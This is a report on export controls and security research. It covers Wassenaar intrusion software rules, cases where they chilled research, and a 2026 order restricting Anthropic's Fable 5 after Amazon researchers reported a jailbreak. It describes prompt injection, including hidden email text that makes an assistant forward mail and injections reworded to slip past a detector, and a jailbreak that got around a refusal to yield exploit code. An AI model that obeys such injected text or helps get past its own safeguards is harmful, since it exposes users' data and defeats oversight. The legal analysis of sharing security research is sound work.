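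Ruohonen and Kimppa describe a split among campaigners, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the industry's side and human rights groups in favor of controls. But the two sides disagreed less about the treatment of research than this split suggests. Privacy International had said from the start that responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities should never be subject to export controls, and had promised to campaign against any control on legitimate security tools. It also complained that governments had consulted too little beforehand. It wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the American text lacked strong and clear protections for research.

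Privacy International trusted officials more than the critics did to apply loose wording sensibly. It pointed out that Britain was spending £860 million over five years on cyber security, partly to promote the industry, and was unlikely to want to damage it. It also noted that prosecutors could always decline to bring a case. Both points are reasonable, but knowing that a prosecutor would probably leave her alone is little practical help to a researcher without a lawyer.

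### Two rounds of renegotiation

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list. Removal required the consent of all the other members, more than half of which belonged to the European Union, and the EU had already adopted the controls. At the December 2016 meeting the members agreed only to minor wording changes. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who advised the US delegation, told SecurityWeek that this was disappointing but no reason to panic.

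The Americans did better in December 2017. By the bureau's account, the members made three significant changes:

- The entries for hardware and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software. The old wording had included anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it, which could describe a good many defensive products.
- The controls on technology no longer apply to information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.
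- The software entry no longer covers products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

The Boston researcher could now explain her exploit to the manufacturer without a license, at least in countries that adopted the new text. The United States did so only in 2021, with its own license exception. It is less clear whether she could also explain the technique to a colleague abroad who is studying it but has no part in fixing the phone. Hinck notes that the new text defines disclosure and incident response as processes for sharing information but does not explain how the exemptions apply to particular items. The members left the definition of intrusion software unchanged and added a note that the exemptions do not reduce governments' right to check compliance.

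The changes also did not expressly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) found indications that some governments use the controls to regulate trade in the more advanced kinds of both. This is arguably justified, since an intruder can use a good testing tool as easily as a tester can. But the drafters had told Privacy International that they did not intend to cover exploits, and the study's findings lend some support to researchers who doubted that assurance.

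### Predicted and documented chilling

Most claims from this period about a chilling effect on research are predictions. Bratus and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the definitions "will chill" basic and applied research. Moussouris predicted in 2015 that they would hinder researchers from sharing and publishing important work, and Rob Graham, another security researcher, said they came close to outlawing the field. These experts' reading of the text was sound, but the 2013 version never took effect in the United States. Testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a Washington think tank, noted that there was still no comprehensive data for weighing the costs and benefits of controls on new technologies and emerging markets.

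A researcher's blog post, *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), argued that governments could chill research without using their new power. This is plausible, and it means that a lack of prosecutions doesn't show the controls were harmless. It also makes the claim hard to test. The best available evidence comes from people who changed their plans and said why, and three such cases come up repeatedly.

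VUPEN, a French company, found software flaws and sold exploits for them to governments. James Gannon, who ran a security firm, described its reaction to the controls in a 2015 guest post for the Internet Governance Project. VUPEN announced on its website that it considered the new controls applicable to its products and research, and that it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries. It later cut back most of its public websites and social media accounts. Gannon also mentions a rumor, which many people believed, that VUPEN was considering a move to a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

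The announcement shows that the controls changed how a company did business before any court had interpreted them. It is weak evidence of harm to research, because VUPEN sold intrusion tools to governments, and making such a seller choosier about which governments it supplies is close to what the campaigners wanted. But it undermines the drafters' claim that the text did not cover exploits, since VUPEN concluded that it did, despite its commercial interest in agreeing with them.

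Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored Pwn2Own, a series of contests in which researchers break into popular devices for prize money and the manufacturers learn how they did it. In September 2015 the organizer, Dragos Ruiu, announced that HP would not take part in that November's mobile phone contest in Tokyo because its lawyers were worried about how Japan had implemented the controls. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, Ruiu called this "the first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. According to Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement*, the research passes in real time from the contestant to HP and from HP to the manufacturer. In a statement reported by SC Media, HP blamed the complexity of getting licenses that quickly.

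In *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*, Goodin (2015) reported Ruiu's claim that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million researching the changes. The US bureau had estimated that the paperwork for a license application would take 58 minutes. The figures measure different things, and HP's is secondhand. Still, working out whether and how a rule applies can evidently cost far more than complying with it, and few independent researchers could pay for that legal work.

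This is the best documented of the three cases. HP, a large company with good lawyers, gave up a lawful contest that helped manufacturers fix their phones, and it named the controls as the reason. But the original wording of the controls did not make it impossible to hold the contest in Japan. HP later gave up the Zero Day Initiative, and under its new owner, Trend Micro, the contest took place in Tokyo on November 1 and 2, 2017, a month before the members amended the text, with more than $500,000 in prizes on offer (Trend Micro, 2017). Childs (2017), in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, counted six groups of contestants and expected the largest mobile contest yet. Trend Micro may have obtained licenses, found another way to arrange the transfers or judged the risk differently.

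Grant Willcox, an ethical hacking student at the University of Northumbria in England, wrote his final-year dissertation on ways around EMET, a free Microsoft tool that makes software flaws harder to exploit. In the summer of 2015 he published it without several pages that described working exploits. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) quoted him as saying that "the Wassenaar Arrangement and the uni's ethics board" had forbidden him to release them. According to a summary on the news site Slashdot, *Chilling Effect of the Wassenaar Arrangement On Exploit Research*, nobody took legal advice.

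Willcox left exploits out of his published dissertation, whereas most claims of a chilling effect don't identify anything missing from the public record. But the export controls were only one of two causes, and nobody can tell whether the ethics board would have objected to the exploits anyway. The law may not have required the cut either, because it exempts material in the public domain, although it is debatable whether that exemption protects the person who first makes something public. The British export authority issued guidance on intrusion software only in August, after the dissertation had come out. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, the guidance had no legal force and included advice that exporters consult a lawyer. Willcox's decision looks like a real chilling effect, since the material he cut may well have been lawful to publish.

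Threatpost, a security news site, called Willcox's work "one of the few publicly reported casualties" of the arrangement. Surely one reason there are so few is that people who drop a project rarely announce it. But thousands of people in the affected countries were finding and reporting flaws in these years, and many were eager to publicize any harm from the controls. If researchers had been abandoning work on a large scale, more of them would probably have said so.

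### What Europe's licenses reveal

Europe is a better test than the United States because the EU has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015, at first under the original wording. If the controls had caught ordinary research there, governments should have received a large number of licence applications.

Bromley and Maletta collected the licensing figures that EU members reported for systems that generate, control or deliver intrusion software. Members reported 90 licenses from 2015 to 2021, with between 7 (2015) and 25 (2016) a year, and 20 applications for 2022. In 2017 they granted 16 licenses and refused 13, so the controls were more than a formality at least in that year.

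Ninety licenses in seven years can cover only a small fraction of the exchanges between European researchers and foreign companies. The authorities may have read the controls narrowly, as the drafters intended. Researchers may have relied on the exemptions, or continued emailing each other without considering export law. Some may have withheld findings rather than apply for a license, and only this explanation involves a chilling effect. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and Bromley and Maletta warn that the figures are hard to interpret without knowing which products they concern.

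The controls had applied in Finland for about two years when Erka Koivunen, an adviser at the Finnish security company F-Secure, discussed them with SecurityWeek at the end of 2016. Koivunen said that researchers might become unable to collaborate or publish for fear of breaking the rules, but that it was not yet clear whether the fear was unfounded. Someone in that job would probably have heard of abandoned projects if they had been common.

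### Did the controls restrain spyware?

The controls do not seem to have done much to keep spyware from repressive governments, which makes their costs to research harder to accept. Bromley and Maletta still conclude that export controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results". Governments now have an agreed technical description of the most dangerous tools. License applications record who sells what to whom, a government can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it, and prosecutors can charge a company that exports without permission. At least 64 states apply the Wassenaar list, and they are home to 95% of the 188 companies the study identified as makers of spyware and other surveillance tools.

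Most of these results are powers and records. They do not show how many journalists or dissidents escaped surveillance because a government refused a license, and that number would be hard to determine. Some evidence suggests the controls had limited effect. After they took effect, FinFisher reportedly moved its spyware work to offices in countries outside the arrangement, although other companies stayed and complied. One European maker of surveillance systems saw advantages in being subject to controls, including more political support from its own government.

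Governments have also licensed sales that the campaigners of 2013 would have wanted refused. Bromley and Maletta cite a press report that Greece admitted licensing the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. The controls apply only when something crosses a border, so they may miss a company that breaks into phones for a foreign client from its own offices. It is also unclear how they apply to spyware that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy.

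According to Bromley and Maletta, many observers credit US measures against particular companies with a significant effect. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on its Entity List, which requires a license for exports to the companies it names. It added several firms behind the Predator spyware in 2023, and the Treasury sanctioned people and companies linked to Predator in 2024. Visa bans for people involved in misuse and limits on what US agencies could buy strengthened these measures. An Entity List entry can still cause trouble for people who do business with the listed company. But because it names a company rather than defining an exploit, a researcher with no dealings with NSO Group does not have to work out whether her email is technology for developing intrusion software.

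## Would export rules cover an attack prompt or a paper about one?

A researcher who emails a prompt injection to a colleague abroad may have to ask whether she is exporting technology for intrusion software. The United States and the European Union still use the 2013 definition of that term, and no regulator or court appears to have decided whether it covers text written for a language model. The main official guidance in the United States is *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers 34 questions about its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau wrote the answers months before ChatGPT appeared, and none mentions prompts.

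Whether an attack prompt counts as intrusion software matters less for the prompt itself than for related tools and explanations. The control list covers tools and know-how for intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. The bureau confirms that this exclusion applies even to unpublished, working exploits, though separate arms rules may apply to military ones. So if an attack prompt counts as intrusion software, a researcher can still send it to most countries without a license, but she might need one for a program that writes such prompts or an unpublished explanation of how to write them. If it doesn't count, the intrusion software entries don't cover the prompt, the program or the explanation.

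### The definition, element by element

The US definition matches the one in the EU's current list, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (European Commission, 2025). *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) quotes the US text in full. In brief, the definition covers software that is designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections and that also takes or changes data or redirects a program. The hidden text in the sales pitch, which made the manager's assistant send her correspondence to a stranger, is a good test of this definition.

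**Is the text software?** The University of Washington's *Software* gives the US definition as a collection of computer programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". The EU list describes a program as a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. The hidden text is a sequence of English instructions saved in an email, which the assistant converts into a command to the mail program. A script in an ordinary programming language is also only text until another program reads it, and nobody doubts that a script is software.

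The argument against treating a prompt as software is that a programming language fixes what each line of a script does, while a model uses a prompt as material for predicting a reply. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when they ran them again. The model, not the attacker, writes the executable command. If English that leads a computer to act is software, so is a manager's request for a summary. This seems the better argument when the prompt is a bare string, but a script that submits the string and checks the reply is software on any reading.

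**Does it evade monitoring or defeat protections?** The EU list defines protective countermeasures as "techniques designed to ensure the safe execution of code", with sandboxing as one example. Training a model to ignore strangers' commands is not obviously such a technique, because the code that runs the model executes safely whether or not the model obeys. The attacker misuses the manager's permission for the assistant to send mail, so the injection doesn't break out of anything either. The best counterargument is that sandboxing is only an example, and that an assistant that turns text into actions is in effect executing the text, but this reads the definition very broadly.

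The wording on monitoring tools fits prompt injection more easily. It covers software that monitors behavior or processes on a device, including firewalls and intrusion detection systems, which often inspect incoming traffic for signs of attack. A classifier that checks incoming email for injections does much the same job. An attacker who rewords an injection until the classifier misses it has arguably designed it to avoid detection. White type on a white background doesn't count, because it hides the text from the manager, not from a monitoring tool.

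**Does it take data or redirect the program?** Either effect is enough, and the email attack clearly takes data, since the manager's correspondence leaves her account. Redirecting the program means changing the "standard execution path" of a program or process so that outside instructions can run. Prompt injection arguably does this, because the assistant was supposed to write a summary and followed a stranger's instructions instead. The counterargument is that the software running the model performs the same kind of calculation whatever the email contains, and an assistant that chooses its own next step has no standard path to leave. The dispute matters only for injections that neither take nor change data, such as one that makes the assistant praise a product in its summary.

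Jailbreaks fit the definition less well because the user is normally entitled to use the model, and the model returns newly written text rather than somebody's files. A lawyer could argue that any reply extracts information from a computer, but that reading would also cover ordinary search queries.

Software must meet every part of the definition to count as intrusion software, so a bare attack string probably does not qualify, but an injection packaged in code and tuned to evade a detector might well. An official could extend the definition to more strings without stretching its wording much, so a cautious university lawyer will not want to rule that out.

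### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule in October 2021, put it into effect on March 7, 2022, and amended it that May. The two most relevant entries are 4D004, which covers software tools that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4E001.c, which covers the technology for developing intrusion software. Both require a license for every country except Canada, unless an exception applies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

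The most useful exception for researchers is the 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure, which the US rule includes as a note to entry 4E001. The rule defines this as "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability" to people or organizations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analyzing it with them. The exchange must be "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability".

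Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so it is debatable whether a researcher can share an attack for the purpose of resolving the flaw, as the definition requires. No authority has ruled on a flaw of this kind, but the broader reading, under which reducing the flaw counts as resolving it, is more convincing. The definition depends on the purpose of the exchange, not on its success, and a company that filters out the attack or removes the assistant's permission to send mail has resolved something. In its guidance, the bureau refers to people who "identify, triage, mitigate and otherwise address" vulnerabilities. Akin Gump compares the definition with an international standard on disclosure and concludes that it covers searching, testing and collaborating as well as reporting. Under a strict reading, which would require the aim of a complete fix, researchers would lose the exemption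 for the flaws that companies find hardest to fix.

The limit on recipients is a bigger obstacle. The bureau's examples of people responsible for remediation include software developers, system administrators, bug bounty organizers and standards organizations. For the email attack, they probably include the maker of the model, the maker of the assistant and the manager's IT department. A professor abroad who studies prompt injection has nothing to repair, and the bureau says the exception would not apply to such a recipient.

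Some commenters on the 2021 rule objected to this. One pointed out that researchers also share information about vulnerabilities when they are not fixing a particular one. The bureau declined to widen the definition in its reply (Federal Register, 2022). It said that much of what worried the commenters, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products, was never subject to the controls. That is more reassuring for a researcher who describes a class of attack than for one who explains in detail how to build a working example.

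The note also covers only technology and, as Soliman and colleagues point out, does not exempt disclosure activities in general. A researcher who wants to send the program that generates her injections has to rely on License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which also covers technology that the note leaves out. The exception's current text, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets different limits for different recipients.

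| Where the recipient is | Private person or company | Government body, or someone acting for one |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including Britain, France and Japan | No license needed | No license needed |
| Countries that the US lists only over nuclear, chemical, biological or missile concerns, such as Saudi Arabia and Pakistan | No license needed | License needed |
| Countries that it lists over national security or arms embargoes, such as China and Venezuela | License needed, except for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and favored recipients such as banks and hospitals | License needed |
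| Embargoed countries: Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, as of August 2022 | License needed | License needed |

In the two middle rows, sending tools to government recipients requires a license even when the purpose is to fix a flaw, with narrow exceptions for some public bodies in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. "Government" here includes state-run research institutes and telecommunications companies in which a state holds at least 25% of the votes. If a state-owned phone company in Saudi Arabia runs an email assistant with the flaw, the researcher can explain the attack to its engineers under the note to 4E001, but might need a license to send them the program that tests for it.

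An exporter also cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against information or a computer system without authorization from its owner, operator or administrator. Soliman and colleagues warn that the bureau interprets "reason to know" broadly and does not need to show that the exporter was actually aware. This could be a problem for AI research, because researchers often test commercial assistants without asking the companies that run them. She may not be able to use the exception if a colleague abroad plans to do that with her program. It is unclear whether a company's terms of use can count as authorization.

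One company told the bureau that the limits on people acting for governments would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug hunters, because exporters would have to check everyone's affiliations before talking to them. The bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the limits for national security reasons. It estimated that the rule would produce 170 additional license applications a year and cost $2,520. When a commenter called this a gross underestimate, the bureau replied that nobody had supplied better data. The estimate covers the time spent filling in applications, but not the time spent finding out whether one is needed, which HP's lawyers had to do.

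### The exclusion for published work

By publishing, a researcher can avoid nearly all of these questions, including whether a prompt is software and which country a reader lives in. Under section 734.7, reproduced in eCFR's *Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public "without restrictions" on further dissemination. Publication on a public website, at an open conference or in a library is enough.

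The section also exempts manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that a researcher submits to journals or open conferences intending to make them public. A related section, 734.8, exempts the results of "fundamental research" that the researcher intends to publish. Without these exemptions, the first person to make something public would have to export it before it was exempt.

The exclusion has exceptions for some published encryption software and for files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Regulators could in principle add a similar exception for ready-made attack tools, although constitutional limits on restraining speech might prevent it.

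### Five ways to share the same attack

Suppose the worst case, that the email injection does count as intrusion software. The researcher works in the United States and has the string, a written explanation of why it works, and a program that produces variants of it.

**A public paper.** If she puts everything online, all three are outside the regulations, including the program. If she holds back part of the work as too dangerous, the technology or software in that part becomes subject to the regulations, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. She won't necessarily need a license to share it, but she has to check.

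**An unpublished draft sent to a co-author abroad.** Section 734.7 expressly mentions foreign co-authors, so a researcher can send a draft to Paris or Beijing if she means the contents to be public once a journal accepts them. If the two have agreed to leave an appendix out of the final paper, she could still send the attack strings in it, but the instructions for adapting them to new targets might be controlled technology. License Exception ACE would cover sending those instructions to a colleague in Paris, but not to one at a state-run institute in Beijing.

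If the instructions in the same appendix are controlled, sharing them with a foreign colleague in her own laboratory is a deemed export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing the colleague a document or explaining it aloud can count as sharing. ACE permits deemed exports to a Chinese doctoral student who is not acting for a government, but not to an Iranian one. If the instructions are going into the paper, she can share them with either student.

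A disclosure embargo may also suspend the exclusion for fundamental research until the embargo expires. Results count as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them, and a researcher who promises a company 90 days of silence has arguably accepted a restriction. During that time she can still discuss the attack with the company under the note on vulnerability disclosure, but a conversation with an outside expert might need another exemption. The regulations allow a sponsor to review a paper for patent problems or for the sponsor's confidential information, but they do not extend that allowance to a company that wants a veto for security reasons.

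Under the bureau's guidance, a researcher needs no authorization to disclose an exploit privately to a foreign vendor, even if the two agree never to publish it. The exploit is not on the control list, and the note exempts the explanation if its purpose is to fix the flaw. Only the program that generates variants needs license exception ACE, which covers exports to private companies in nearly every country when the purpose is disclosure.

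**A gated dataset of attack strings.** Suppose she collects thousands of strings and gives them only to researchers who apply, prove who they are and promise not to pass them on. That promise restricts further dissemination, so the dataset is not "published". This may not matter if it contains only strings, because intrusion software is not on the list. But useful datasets usually include more, such as notes on why each attack works and code for producing new ones. Most applicants will be studying attacks, not repairing a product, so the vulnerability disclosure exemption won't cover them. She has to rely on ACE and check each applicant's country and government connections, and perhaps ask what they plan to attack.

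Export law protects restricted release less than other ways of sharing knowledge, which is perverse when the restriction is meant to limit misuse. Of the two contest teams, Abdelnabi and colleagues made the safer choice under export law by releasing everything publicly, while the restricted release by Dziemian and colleagues, which was meant to limit misuse, needs more legal analysis. The practical burden may be small in their case, because ACE or the disclosure exemption would probably be enough for the British institute and large AI companies among their recipients. An academic without a compliance office who wants to offer a gated dataset worldwide has a harder job.

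**A commercial tool** that writes injections, delivers them to an assistant and manages the results comes closest to the wording of 4D004. The nearest official analogy is the bureau's answer about jailbreaking phones, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. The bureau said that a commercially sold tool "specially designed" to deliver jailbreaking exploits would be subject to control, but a publicly available one would not. Phone exploits are clearly software, so the analogy helps only if injections are software too.

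The seller has some good counterarguments. The bureau says the entries do not cover a scanner that finds vulnerabilities without exploiting them and extracting data, or a testing tool not designed to avoid monitoring. A product that sends harmless test messages to a customer's own assistant might be excluded on either ground. The seller could also keep the program on a server in the United States and run tests for foreign clients from there, which the bureau does not consider an export. If the product includes encryption, the separate encryption controls may apply instead. In 2022 the bureau added an end-use limit to those controls so that exporters could not escape the ACE limit by adding encryption.

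A seller or researcher who is still unsure whether she needs a license can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion or a formal classification. A published answer about prompt injection would also help others.

### Public-domain material in the EU

The EU's current control list, in force since November 15, 2025, also exempts technology and software in the public domain, which it defines as material "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A public paper with its code is therefore about as safe under EU rules as under US rules, and a gated dataset doesn't qualify for the exemption under either.

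Drafts get less protection in the EU than in the United States. The EU definition covers material that is already available, but unlike the American rules, it has no provision for manuscripts sent to co-authors or journals. A researcher in Berlin can send a draft to a colleague in Paris because it stays within the EU, but sending it to Boston could be an export. She might then rely on the exemption for "basic scientific research", which covers work undertaken mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

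Her intention to publish doesn't affect that exemption, although it is the main consideration in the United States. A study of why models confuse the sources of text, like the one by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, could reasonably count as basic research. The case is weaker for a paper on getting messages past a particular company's filter. The exemption applies only to technology, so it would not cover the program that generates her injections, whereas the American exclusion for fundamental research also covers software.

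The EU is more lenient with some commercial tools. Its control list exempts software that a company sells from stock to anyone, without restriction, if the buyer can install it without substantial help. An injection tool sold through an open online checkout might qualify, but it might not if the seller vetted customers first, so here too a more careful seller could get less protection.

Another EU control covers items that are not on the list. Article 5 of the 2021 Dual-use Regulation requires exporters of cyber-surveillance items to notify the authorities if they are aware that a customer intends to use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that the control had seen little use, probably in part because exporters did not understand it. Under the EU's guidelines, an item qualifies only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance,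 and "aware" implies positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A kit for testing assistants would probably not meet that standard. A product built to make dissidents' email assistants forward their correspondence to the secret police could meet it, whether or not its prompts change a program's standard execution path.

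## What happened when a jailbreak report led to export controls?

On June 12, 2026, after officials learned of a jailbreak, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model for all users for 18 days. The order did not restrict publication, but people who find jailbreaks now know that a report can get a product withdrawn within about a day.

### From release to shutdown

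Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government did not object.

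SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, posted publicly on the model's release day that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. He wrote that its method sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task. The post is not known to have led to any restriction on the model, and Anthropic later traced the order to a different report, by researchers at Amazon.

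Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

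Other accounts differ. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. *The Once and Future Fable 3* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions a *Financial Times* report that Jassy discussed only broader concerns, and an anonymous source who said the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered its finding or the government requested the test.

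An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without elaborating. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

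Two weeks later, the government relaxed the order. A June 26 letter allowed a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier.

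### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had advised the US delegation during the Wassenaar renegotiation, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her. She describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request but complied with another, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris considers this defensive work, the same cycle of finding, fixing and testing that security teams go through every day.

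Anthropic's "exploit code" and Moussouris's "test scripts" may well be the same thing, since testing a security fix usually requires triggering the original flaw.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This is good evidence that the report's outputs gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and others with access to the report could repeat the comparison. Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026), although the company chose her as a reader.

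Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter from security professionals asking the administration to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed by June 14, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper, so their signatures show how widely the profession opposed the order but add little independent evidence about what the researchers found.

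Moussouris also denies that the researchers bypassed a safeguard, which goes too far, because Fable 5 had refused to help and they got help anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor bypass. It had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the technique got past the filters only within that margin, so the failure apparently did little harm.

### Why officials treated it as urgent

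The Commerce Department did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, but it contains little about the evidence. Most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from anonymous officials and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

The case for acting quickly starts with Anthropic's own warning that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the general public. As the security researcher Peter Girnus put it in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word." Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos, so only its safeguards kept the public from those dangerous abilities, and researchers had got past them within days. The output in Amazon's report was mild, but a hostile intelligence service would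 ask for something worse. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government could reverse a shutdown in a day, whereas a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would be irreversible.

Sacks wrote that the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused (in a post reported by Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the jailbreak claim was baseless, argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and disputed the request afterwards.

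Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer this argument, because it covered only the tasks in Amazon's report and the government was worried about what else the technique might unlock. Mowshowitz proposes a better test: take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't, and see whether someone using the technique can get Fable 5 to exploit it. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described a test of this kind. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce for the technical evaluations behind the order.

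The argument for urgency also doesn't explain the order's scope. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners and had never relied on Fable 5's safeguards, so a weakness in those safeguards was no reason to end the partners' access. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the model the government wanted the company to fix.

Some officials already wanted controls for other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organizations access to Mythos. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any connection. The jailbreak report may have triggered a decision that was already likely, and a similar report about another company's model might not have led to controls.

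### How an "is informed" letter works

The government usually introduces an export control by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, often after inviting comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security can act much faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a license for a certain kind of transaction, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The breadth of the June order was new, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

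Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal authorities cited in the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. This is an odd basis for the order, which also applied to civilians from other countries, such as the UK. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

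It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. The deemed export rule applies only to a release of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends prompts and gets answers but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and it said in 2016 that being able to access technology is not, by itself, a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

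Commerce could reply that access amounts to release, because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to compiled programs, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work out the source code from one.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers Commerce a better argument. Some of the model's answers might be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop items that the regulations cover, such as software for cyberattacks. Then giving a user abroad detailed instructions for building such software would be an export, but giving them a cooking recipe would not. To justify banning both kinds of answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate them. A jailbreak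 report would therefore be important legal evidence.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal authority for the controls was plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told *Fortune* that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the model and its outputs were informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

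### What the order means for someone with a finding to report

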